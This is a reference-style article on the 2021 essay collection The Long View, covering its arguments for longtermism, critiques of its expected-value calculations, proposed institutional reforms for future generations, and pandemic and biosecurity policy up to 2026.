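# The Long View (2021): Essays on Policy, Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future

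## The book, its contributors and its case for the long-term future

*The Long View: Essays on Policy, Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future* (2021) is a collection of eleven essays on what governments and charitable donors should do for people in the distant future. Natalie Cargill and Tyler M. John edited it while working at Longview Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises wealthy donors. The essays are about *longtermism*, the view that it is particularly important to act now to make the long-term future go well. Some contributors make philosophical arguments for this view. Others largely take it as given and propose changes to British government, pandemic preparedness, climate insurance or the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The full text is free to read online. Richard Fisher's 2023 book of the same title is a separate work.

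FIRST Strategic Insight, a London company that Rupert Goodman founded, published the book, and Longview holds the copyright in the text. In 2021 Cargill and John described Longview as a free advisory service for major donors who want to do the most good possible. It had three priorities: civilisation-threatening disasters, a society with a longer outlook, and research into what the highest priorities should be. Much the same three appeared in mid-2022 in the EA Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy*. (The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.)

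Longview Philanthropy now works on a narrower range of causes than the book covers. It runs two grantmaking programmes and lists ten staff under AI and four under nuclear weapons policy. Political reform, the subject of the book's second part, no longer has its own programme. The organisation's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* includes biological threats as a third concern and offers tailored advice to donors who give over $1 million a year. John made a similar shift and went on to lead grants on the governance of emerging technologies, according to Longview's profile *Dr Tyler John*.

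| Part | Chapter | Author and post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| I. The Longtermism Paradigm | 1. Expanding the Moral Circle to Future Generations | Natalie Cargill, founder and chief executive, Longview Philanthropy |
| | 2. The Moral Case for Long-term Thinking | Hilary Greaves (director), William MacAskill (senior research fellow) and Elliott Thornley (doctoral student), Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
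| | 3. Navigating the Next Century's Challenges | Martin Rees, Astronomer Royal and fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge |
| II. Policymaking for the Long Term | 4. Longtermist Institutional Reform | Tyler M. John, head of research, Longview Philanthropy; William MacAskill |
| | 5. Lessons from the British Welfare State for Future Generations Legislation | Lord John Bird, co-founder, *The Big Issue* magazine |
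| | 6. The Challenge of Effective Long-term Thinking in the UK Government … | Lord Robert Kerslake, former head of the Home Civil Service and chair of the Peabody Trust, a housing charity; Christine Wagg, its archivist |
| | 7. A Little Bit of Funding Goes a Long Way | Sam Hilton, co-coordinator, All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations |
| III. Problem Areas | 8. Biosecurity, Longtermism, and Global Catastrophic Biological Risks | Jaime Yassif, senior fellow, Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit |
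| | 9. Utilising Insurance for Climate Risk Reduction in the UK | Lord Des Browne, vice-chair, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| | 10. Ensuring the Safety of Artificial Intelligence | Amanda Askell, research scientist at the AI company Anthropic |
| IV. Towards a Longtermist Culture | 11. Traversing the Garden of Forking Paths More Wisely | Hiski Haukkala, professor of international relations, Tampere University, Finland |

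Several chapters date from 2020. Haukkala mentions writing in the summer of that year, and Rees looks ahead to the 2021 Glasgow climate conference.

That puts the writing close to *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who also wrote the foreword to *The Long View*. *The Precipice* is about *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In 2025, Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, a much larger academic volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. It is open access, runs to 608 pages and includes both supporters and critics of longtermism. Greaves, MacAskill, Thornley, John and Askell all wrote for it. *The Long View* has no chapter against longtermism.

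### Two routes to the same concern

A *moral circle* is the boundary around those whose interests a person or society values for their own sake. Cargill argues that campaigners and their funders have widened it over the past three centuries, and that donors should now extend it to future generations. John Howard, for example, spent £30,000 of his own money exposing the state of European prisons. The history shows that such campaigns can win, but Cargill concedes that nobody knows how many prison reformers failed before Howard. Without that number, a donor cannot judge the odds of a new attempt.

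Rees's argument doesn't depend on forecasts beyond the next few generations. He writes that this is the first of Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere, and that population growth, species loss, climate change and AI will all be challenges. He objects to policymakers' practice of discounting future benefits by 1 to 7 per cent a year. At 7 per cent, a benefit a century away counts for little more than a thousandth of the same benefit today.

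### A vast future, whatever the date

The book's philosophical case rests on its second chapter, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, in which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend *strong longtermism*, the claim that in many situations an action's effect on the long-run future is its most important feature. By the long run they mean anything more than about a century away. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) spell out the claim at greater length in *The case for strong longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

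The argument has four premises. The expected number of future people is vast. The date of an event does not affect its moral importance. Some actions people can take now predictably change which lasting state the world ends up in. And people are obliged to bring about very large benefits when doing so requires little sacrifice.

"In expectation" means an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of £300 has an expected value of £3. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the sum is

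0.001 × 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ people per century = 10¹⁴ people,

or 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. The authors regard this as cautious, since it leaves out settlement beyond the Earth and every future shorter than a billion years. Even so, everyone in the sum lives in a scenario to which it gives a 999 in 1,000 chance of never happening. Larger estimates lean on remote possibilities still more heavily. Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main figure, and they point out that a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² people.

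Greaves and colleagues argue against what economists call *pure time preference*, which means valuing a good less only because it comes later. They accept that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for the rich. Joy and suffering do not lose value in that way. Suppose someone can save one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now, with no other consequences. It seems clear to them that one should save the two. The example is persuasive against discounting for delay alone. It leaves open whether people may give extra weight to their own children or fellow citizens, because that depends on closeness rather than timing. It also doesn't rule out discounting for the probability that nobody will be alive to benefit.

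### Lasting states and the price of a life

A large future matters in practice only if people can affect it deliberately, and Greaves and colleagues argue that they sometimes can. Their argument answers the objection that the world is too complicated for anyone to predict an action's effects centuries from now, so donors should stick to results they can foresee. They agree about most actions but make an exception for those that affect *persistent states*, conditions that tend to last once the world reaches them. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows about a putting green. The ball's position from moment to moment is unpredictable, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. Human extinction is a persistent state, so reducing its probability improves the long-run future, and this takes no forecast of what people will do with the time they gain.

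The authors' worked example is asteroid defence. They use Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 10¹⁴ people gives 50 million expected lives saved, at a cost of $400 each. They estimate that giving to the best short-term charities saves roughly four lives per £10,000, or £2,500 a life.

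That $400 figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill also costed a different asteroid project, a $1.2 billion search for the remaining objects more than ten kilometres across, using later and much lower estimates of the danger. They assumed a 1 in 150 million chance of a collision in the next century, a 1 per cent chance that the collision would end humanity, and a 5 per cent cut in that chance if people had warning. With 10¹⁴ future people, the search would cost more than $3 million per life saved, against about $4,000 for bed nets against malaria. They acknowledge that the example supports their thesis only on their larger population figures. Pandemic preparedness, at around $5,000 a life, is also slightly less cost-effective than bed nets.

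At the population figure in *The Long View*, the case for the long-term future rests heavily on AI. Greaves and colleagues write that if £1 billion of grants could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.001 per cent is a supposition, and the chapter gives no evidence for it. Greaves and MacAskill do give grounds for the same number. They put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent or more, and suggest that $1 billion of careful spending might reduce that chance by a hundredth. They add that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of such work.

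If none of these projects looks good enough today, Greaves and colleagues suggest paying for research into what would work, or investing the money in a fund until a better opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill infer that a sceptic must be nearly certain that no worthwhile option exists now or ever will. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks we cannot influence the far future at all. But it doesn't tell a donor how much that influence would cost, and the fund would need trustees who still share its purpose decades later.

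A second objection is that extinction may not be so bad. On a *person-affecting* view, ethics is about making people's lives go well, and adding more good lives gains nothing. The 50 million lives in the asteroid sum are mostly lives that would otherwise never begin, so on this view they count for little or nothing. People who expect future lives to be bad overall, or who give suffering more weight than happiness, may reach a similar verdict. The chapter answers that extinction is only one of the persistent states that could come about. AI systems with great influence over human affairs could endure indefinitely, because their code can be copied, and climate change could leave later generations permanently worse off. Anyone who cares how future lives go has reason to care about both. This answer supports the general conclusion but not the sums, which all count lives that would be lost or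 saved. The chapter gives no alternative sums for longtermists who hold a person-affecting view.

Greaves and colleagues also argue that people have a duty to fund longtermist work. They imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond for her football. The passer-by may refuse, even if wading in would do more good than harm. But if the child is drowning, refusing is wrong, and they argue that this is because the benefit is now enormous while the passer-by still only gets wet clothes. They see funding longtermist work as like the second case. The principle is plausible, and it fits best a donor who has already decided to give and only has to choose where, since changing the recipient costs the donor nothing. But it applies only if longtermist projects really are many times better than the alternatives, so any doubt about their cost-effectiveness also weakens the case for the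 duty.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a later chapter written with Tarsney, Greaves returns to the question of how much such a duty would demand. They find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

### If the danger does not pass

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves and MacAskill, raised the most direct objection to the numbers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the moral premises for the sake of argument and asks how long the future can be if it is as dangerous as many longtermists believe.

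In the simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − *r*)², of surviving three (1 − *r*)³, and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives an expected future worth

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Put Ord's one in six in place of *r* and the answer is 5*v*. Humanity could expect about five more centuries, or 50 billion people where Greaves and colleagues have 100 trillion. Matheny's asteroid system would then save 25,000 lives in expectation, at $800,000 each. (Thorstad's own formula, *fv*/*r* for a cut of size *f* in this century's risk, also credits the system with saving the present century, and gives about $670,000.)

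| | Cost per life with 10¹⁴ future people | Cost per life with a constant one-in-six risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection, on Matheny's figures | $400 | $800,000 |
| AI grants, on the supposed 0.001 per cent | £1 | £2,000 |
| Best short-term charities | £2,500 | £2,500 |

The hypothetical AI grants still do roughly as well as the best short-term charities, but they lose the overwhelming advantage that the argument for a duty depends on. In this model, a higher risk makes each point of protection worth less, because the future it protects is shorter. This is surprising, since one would expect a higher risk to make protection more urgent.

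Thorstad then tries to repair the longtermist's case. If each century is worth more than the last by a steady amount, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. *High risk, low reward* shows that if a single action could remove a tenth of the risk from every century to come, it would be worth five-ninths as much as the present century. The *time of perils* hypothesis does restore the enormous values. It holds that risk stays high for a few centuries while humanity learns to manage new technology, then drops to a very low level. Thorstad considers this hypothesis poorly supported.

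The simple model comes from Ord, but the assumption of constant risk is Thorstad's. Ord's estimate of one in six is for the years up to 2100, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites him for the view that the danger will soon fall. Greaves and colleagues cannot be assuming constant high risk either. At a steady one in six per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about one in eighty million. To have a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting ten million centuries at a steady rate, humanity would need a risk below one in a million per century. The 0.1 per cent in their calculation must therefore already represent a small chance that the risk falls very low and stays there. If that chance were zero, the asteroid system would cost $800,000 per life.

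Matthew Rendall, who had already disputed Thorstad's treatment of space travel in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that some dangers come only once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, the risk may not recur, and a benign system might even suppress the other threats. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, which he calls a subjective judgement. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues more generally that uncertainty about the model is enough to sustain the case for preventing catastrophes. If there is a 10 per cent chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity reaches it after escaping one catastrophe, the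 value of preventing that catastrophe falls only a hundredfold. A commenter on the post replied that the case now needs extra premises, among them that a dangerous technology could later remove all the other dangers, and that many people will find these harder to accept.

The reply succeeds against the objection from constant risk, but it remains disputed how small the chance of lasting safety is and how much protection money can buy. On Matheny's figures, the asteroid system is as cost-effective as bed nets once the expected number of future people reaches 10¹³, which requires a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving the billion years. It would be bold to claim to know that the chance is lower. On the asteroid figures that Greaves and MacAskill use, however, the break-even chance is around 90 per cent, unless people settle other worlds. With break-even chances this far apart, the answer depends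 on estimates that nobody can check against experience. It also depends on whether a tiny probability of an immense benefit should count in full. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that assuming it should is controversial, but their argument may not work without that assumption.

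## Why governments neglect future generations, and the reforms proposed

Donors can pay for research, but an asteroid defence system or a national vaccine stockpile requires a government. Governments together spend over $25 trillion a year, yet elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the fourth chapter of Cargill and John's collection, John and MacAskill try to explain this and propose reforms. Their subject is *political short-termism*, the tendency of governments to favour near-term over long-term effects more than is justified.

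John and MacAskill attribute governments' neglect of future generations to lack of knowledge, to motives and to institutions. Lack of knowledge includes poor use of available facts. When COVID-19 appeared, they suggest, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, rather than basing forecasts on the new virus's own rate of spread and death rate. As for motives, politicians tend to favour their friends, family and community, all of whom are alive now. Institutions can stop even a well-informed government that cares about future generations from acting. A flood barrier, for instance, costs money before the next election but brings most of its benefits afterwards. Voters may also oppose the barrier if they expect a later government to divert the money.

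Some discounting of the future is rational, as the chapter acknowledges. If nobody can tell whether a policy will help anyone in 2080, its expected benefit is smaller, and only better information can change that. The chapter doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes to the neglect, which makes it harder to choose a remedy. For example, more research will do little to influence a minister who already knows the facts but is focused on winning the next election.

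### Research inside government

The mildest of the four reforms is a research institute inside government, which would mainly address lack of knowledge. It would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the expected effects of policies. To shield it from the election cycle, John and MacAskill would let it set its own agenda, and suggest that professional associations could choose its researchers. The law might also require legislators to read and respond to its reports.

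The chapter's main evidence is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels in the 1980s helped to save about $60 billion. The office was evidently good at technical advice, but neither figure shows that it made Congress look further ahead. Congress abolished it in 1995, which is some evidence against the chapter's claim that moderate reforms are less likely to be repealed, since the office was a moderate reform that could only advise.

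Governments can also fail to act on good advice. Kerslake, a former head of the civil service, recalls that the British government's Foresight programme published a study of future flooding in 2004, but investment in flood prevention rose only after many more severe floods.

### Citizens who speak for the future

A *futures assembly* is a permanent body of randomly chosen citizens who advise government on behalf of future generations. John and MacAskill recommend 50 to 250 members, paid about as much as national legislators and serving full-time for about two years. That is long enough to learn the job and, they hope, too short for interest groups to capture the members. The assembly would choose its own topics and could summon experts. It addresses motives by giving members the sole task of considering future people, and it addresses institutional pressures because no member needs to win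 an election or raise campaign money.

No government had set up such a body when they wrote, so their evidence comes from temporary assemblies. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion and substantially shaped the country's climate plan. The assembly is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can handle a divisive subject and that politicians will sometimes act on their advice. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because abortion law mostly concerns people alive today and the assembly worked through a set list of questions, whereas a futures assembly would have to find its own.

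Researchers in Japan have tested more directly whether people take a longer view when told to speak for the future. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who founded this approach, reviews a decade of results in *Future design* (2025). In the first experiment, groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one they chose. Option A paid the first group 3,600 yen and option B 2,700. If a group took A, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group, so groups that kept choosing A would get 3,600 yen, then 2,700, then 1,800 and so on. If a group took B, the next group faced the same options.

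In some of these chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member was still paid from the current group's money. Of the 35 groups with such a representative, 21 chose B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one. The representatives seem to have persuaded their colleagues as well as adding their own votes, since 54 per cent of the other members in their groups eventually favoured B, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without a representative. One weakness is that the 60 decisions were not independent. They came from only twelve chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

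Later experiments by Saijo's colleagues produced mixed results:

| Place | Change to the procedure | Chose the sustainable option without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | One of three members speaks for later groups | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | The same | about 30% | about 30% |
| Dhaka, second version | All three first choose as if they were the next group, then again as themselves | about 30% | over 80% |
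| Nepal | The group's reasons are published and kept for later generations | 64% | 85% |

The second Dhaka result suggests that it helps if everyone has to take the side of future generations for a while. That is encouraging for futures assemblies, whose members would all have that task. But the students in Japan were dividing the equivalent of a few tens of pounds, and the experiments don't show that the effect would last through two years of lobbying. Saijo also counts ordinary citizens' assemblies among the procedures in which people stay attached to their present circumstances, so random selection may do little without the instruction to speak for future generations. John and MacAskill list *Demeny voting*, which gives parents extra votes to use for their children, among the reforms that deserve more research, but it has shown no effect in the laboratory.

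One objection is that nobody knows what future people will want. The experiments avoid this problem because the later groups plainly wanted more yen, but real cases are harder. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to imagine that they were living in 2060, and they wore traditional festival coats to help them do it. They proposed a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, a famous author who had climbed the local mountain, though people in 2060 may not care about him. In a later session on the water supply, which people will certainly still need in 2060, residents proposed higher water charges, and the town then introduced them.

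In the book's last chapter, Haukkala similarly concedes that we cannot infer future people's preferences with any certainty, except that they would probably like to exist and to realise their potential. He concludes that the present generation should keep options open and avoid irreversible choices. This advice is useful to a proxy who is objecting to something irreversible, such as the loss of a species, but much less useful to one who must choose between lower public debt and more railways.

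A futures assembly's legitimacy is also open to question, because future people cannot appoint its members or dismiss them for doing the job badly. John and MacAskill reply that a random sample is statistically representative of the population, so its advice would have an authority close to that of a public consensus. But the sample represents only today's public, so its advice carries no mandate from future people, though it is worth knowing what citizens think after careful discussion. The lack of a mandate matters fairly little as long as the advice is not binding.

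### A legislative house and its pensions

John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Its members would be chosen by lottery, with some places perhaps reserved for experts. Either house could propose laws, but both would have to pass them. The upper house's only constitutional duty would be to set and pursue measurable long-term goals, in consultation with an independent research body. A strong constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people against either house, but unelected members could still block ordinary laws that most voters want. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and intend it for the coming decades and centuries.

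The upper house is mainly a remedy for bad institutional incentives, and its most original feature is a pension that depends on results. Suppose its members vote in 2030 to build an expensive sea wall that will start to matter around 2060. The house sitting in 2060 sets their pensions, between £20,000 and £60,000 a year. If the wall has kept a city dry, they can expect the higher figure. The 2060 members have to judge carefully too, because their own pensions depend on the house of 2090, which may cut them if they rewarded a project that helped people in 2060 but harmed people in 2090. Members in 2030 therefore have some financial reason to care about 2090, even if they don't expect to live that long.

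The scheme works best for results that people can observe within a lifetime, and John and MacAskill suggest an age limit so that members live long enough to receive their reward. It is less suited to the book's central concern. If a house pays for an asteroid defence like Matheny's, the world of 2060 will almost certainly look the same as it would have without one. A later house could still reward the decision as a sensible precaution, but it would have no outcome to judge by.

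The pension also depends on the house lasting long enough to pay it. With elections every five years, a pension promised in 2030 for 2060 would have to survive about six of them. Israel had a Commissioner for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude from these cases that offices with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government, and that gentler reforms should come first. These are only two cases, and the end of the Office of Technology Assessment shows that weak offices can be closed too, although that one lasted 23 years.

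Kerslake and Wagg, the chair and archivist of a London housing trust, offer it as an example of a longer commitment. The banker George Peabody founded the trust in 1862, and its trustees aimed for a 3 per cent return so that it could keep building. By 2020 it had 66,000 homes. They think government could copy its long-term planning, but an insiders' account of one successful trust cannot show how well charities usually plan.

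### Lord Bird's bill

The remaining reform, the *posterity impact assessment*, came closest to becoming British law. It is a required published study of how a law or policy would affect future generations, modelled on the environmental assessments that many countries demand for building projects. John and MacAskill would require one for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The requirement addresses lack of knowledge by making someone do the research, and it addresses institutional causes by giving the opposition findings it can use to embarrass the government. In a stricter version, legislators would also have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The assessments would have no cutoff date and would not give effects less weight merely because they occur later. The Nepal experiment gives some support to the idea that people choose differently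 when future generations can read their reasons.

Lord Bird based his Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill on a 2015 Welsh act, which requires public bodies to set and pursue long-term wellbeing objectives and created a commissioner to oversee them. He admits that officials' thinking has been hard to change under the act. In the book, he argues from the history of the welfare state. He thinks its founders planned in 1948 for a workforce of manual labourers whose jobs were likely to disappear, and left those workers' grandchildren poor. Bird asks whether a future generations commission could have foreseen this. Perhaps it could, but the founders were also trying to plan for the future, and it isn't obvious that a commission in 1948 would have made better forecasts.

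Under the 2020 version of his bill, a public body that proposed a change in policy or spending would have to either assess its effects on future generations at least 25 years ahead and state how it would reduce any harm, or publish its reasons for deciding that no assessment was necessary. John and MacAskill describe the assessments as universally required, but the second option would let a reluctant department avoid them. The 25-year minimum is also much shorter than the century after which Greaves and colleagues consider the long run to begin.

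According to UK Parliament's summary, that first version included a single commissioner and required companies to consider their effects on national wellbeing. The revised version replaced the commissioner with a commission, and its summary no longer mentions companies. The Lords passed it on 4 February 2022, and Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, took it up in the Commons, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022). The latest text in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* is the version that reached the Commons four days later. Bird tried again in the next session, but that bill is no longer before Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23*. It doesn't seem to have been debated. In Parallel Parliament's *Bill Debates*, the next bill Bird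 spoke on was the 2026 act that removed the two-child limit from Universal Credit, a welfare benefit.

### What £38,000 bought

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of UK parliamentarians, helped the campaign for the bill. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded it in 2017. Hilton, who ran it from March 2019, reports that it spent £38,000 between then and April 2020, mostly on the equivalent of one full-time employee. Over that time its membership rose from 23 to 75, and it held eleven events. Use of the phrase "future generations" in parliamentary debates rose by 40 per cent. The only result he calls a significant success was a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk management, which the group had requested.

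This is the group's assessment of its own work, and it has no comparison to show what would have happened without the group. Hilton's own account suggests other explanations. The number of MPs in the group more than doubled in the two months after the December 2019 election, when many new MPs were looking for causes and Brexit no longer filled the timetable. Browne's chapter confirms part of the story about the committee, that the Lords recommended the inquiry after a proposal from Rees, an APPG officer. But Rees had also founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and the country was in the middle of a pandemic, so he might well have made the proposal without the group.

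Even so, £38,000 is very little money, and a small contribution to a national inquiry into disasters could justify it, depending on what the government did with the committee's advice. Hilton expected a good reception because governments carry out about 40 per cent of select committee recommendations, but he was writing before the committee had reported. The group's staff were later provided by the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank Hilton co-directs, according to APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*.

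Haukkala doubts that any such reform will work as intended without cultural change, because leaders need voters who reward long-term thinking. He suggests giving everyone a stone ring at birth to remind them of their duty to the future. Reforms may also change culture, and John and MacAskill cite research finding that laws have a profound effect on moral attitudes.

### The UN declaration and the offices that followed

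In September 2024 world leaders at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. The Secretary-General had proposed a Special Envoy to promote it. UN staff completed terms of reference and a budget for the post, but in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund it. Tilbury reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026) that the appointment was still on hold in August 2026. The UN has instead been setting up a network of staff across its agencies to encourage long-term thinking, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Member states will review progress in 2028.

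Some governments have started their own schemes. The Netherlands has a "Generation Test" that assesses whether policies are fair between generations, according to *One Year in Practice* by the School of International Futures (SOIF). Kenya's Senate has a Futures Caucus, according to SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*. SOIF campaigns for the declaration and for the envoy's appointment.

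The European Commission has moved faster than the UN. It has a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, and in March 2026 it adopted a strategy that commits it to using foresight and impact assessments in making policy. Tilbury, who advises the Commission on future generations, praises it for turning a declaration into a strategy and a named commissioner within eighteen months. The strategy also adds a "Youth Check" on major proposals to the Commission's formal rules for policymaking. The check is similar in form to a posterity impact assessment, but it covers effects on young people, who are already alive and can vote now or will be able to soon.

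## Preventing pandemics and insuring against climate disasters

The book's third part begins with disease. In *Biosecurity, Longtermism, and Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif argues that leaders should use the shock of COVID-19 to prepare for something much worse. She wrote in late 2020 as a senior fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for many of the measures she proposes.

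A *global catastrophic biological risk* is the risk of a biological event with devastating consequences for whole populations. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, because the survivors could probably rebuild. The difference matters because the calculations in the book's second chapter are based mostly on preventing extinction. Yassif gives no probability for either kind of event, so a donor cannot use those calculations to evaluate her proposals. But most of the proposals would also help in ordinary epidemics, and that benefit doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts.

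Yassif calls COVID-19 a "warning shot". It showed leaders that a virus could reach every continent and potentially infect 40 to 70 per cent of the world's population, which made it easier to discuss worse events. It also showed that countries need plans for diseases nobody has seen before. Vaccines take time, so governments must be able to expand other public health measures quickly when hospitals are full. She thinks systems for doing this might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The World Health Organization (WHO) now puts the pandemic's death toll at about 20 million, according to AFP's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel* (2026).

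In her endnotes, Yassif acknowledges that the pandemic may have taught malicious people how much damage a disease can do, and that some longtermists doubt better response plans would help much in the worst cases. NTI disagrees with these longtermists, but Yassif doesn't give its reasons. One reason might be that containing an outbreak early can prevent the worst case from developing.

### States, small groups and AI

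Many longtermists believe that states are the main danger, because they have the most money and the best scientists. Yassif agrees that states matter. A rational government would gain nothing from a global catastrophe, but officials competing for influence and budgets might promote a weapons programme that their leaders don't want. A country that cannot get nuclear weapons might also want a biological "doomsday device" as a deterrent.

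She argues that small groups matter because technology is making it easier to synthesise and engineer pathogens, so more people will be able to do it, and some groups would want to use them. Her example is Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult that pursued chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s.

Aum is good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of capability, because its attempts at large-scale attacks repeatedly failed, as Yassif notes. Her case therefore depends on whether technology will give a later group a better chance. Even a very small chance per group can matter if many groups become capable. To use invented numbers, a thousand groups that each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe would together be about as dangerous as one state with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

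AI is one technology that might make more groups capable. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the idea that a chatbot could quickly turn an amateur into a capable biologist. It is weaker evidence against Yassif, who also worried about sophisticated groups and biotechnology in general. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

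In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic takes a more cautious view of a newer model, treating it as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's assessment is a developer's judgement about its own product, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people could do in the laboratory. The findings are compatible because they concern different models and questions. Yassif's claim that technology is increasing the number of capable actors remains plausible, but neither source shows by how much.

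### Six proposals, and a treaty nobody can sign

Yassif's main proposals each address a particular gap:

| Proposal | Gap it would fill |
|---|---|
| A senior UN coordinator for severe biological events | Several agencies share the work, and someone needs to test whether they could respond together |
| Dedicated financing | National budgets need specific money for catastrophic biological risks |
| Agreed triggers for early action | Governments may hesitate while an outbreak grows exponentially |
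| Norms and oversight for research that could be misused | Countries lack a shared way to weigh the benefits of such research against its dangers |
| Controlled access to DNA synthesis | Malicious buyers could exploit legitimate suppliers |
| A way to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin | The WHO investigates public health events and the UN Secretary-General investigates alleged weapons use, but some cases fall in between |

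She expected COVID-19 to make large reforms easier, and diplomats did produce one. Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. But they cannot sign it until they complete an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. Countries that share would receive part of any resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. UN News' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that talks have stalled in a dispute that sets developing countries against the United States and some rich European ones. Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, the treaty needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to UN News' *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard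 against future pandemics* (2025).

The UN's non-binding political declaration on pandemics also ran into trouble. Governments had planned to adopt it by consensus in September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The General Assembly passed it in October by 153 votes to three. In the July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), governments conceded that the world was "still insufficiently prepared". In The Independent Panel's *As Ebola Deaths Rise, the UN Pandemic Declaration Must Deliver Measurable Commitments* (2026), campaigners complained that the draft had no targets, timelines or accountability. COVID-19 evidently created an opening for reform, as Yassif had hoped, but governments have been slow to use it and the United States has left the WHO.

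More money is available for pandemic preparedness than when Yassif wrote her essay. The Pandemic Fund, created in 2022, aims to strengthen countries' ability to prevent and respond to pandemics, and the Pandemic Agreement would add a new financial mechanism. However, the examples in the fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) are outbreaks such as Ebola, dengue and avian influenza. Those are important, but Yassif wanted governments to budget specifically for larger catastrophes.

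In October 2026, the WHO's pandemic intelligence hub adopted a five-year strategy to detect new threats within 24 hours. Faster detection is necessary for early action, but it does not commit anyone to act. Yassif's triggers would define in advance which signals should set off a response, so leaders would not have to start debating this during an outbreak.

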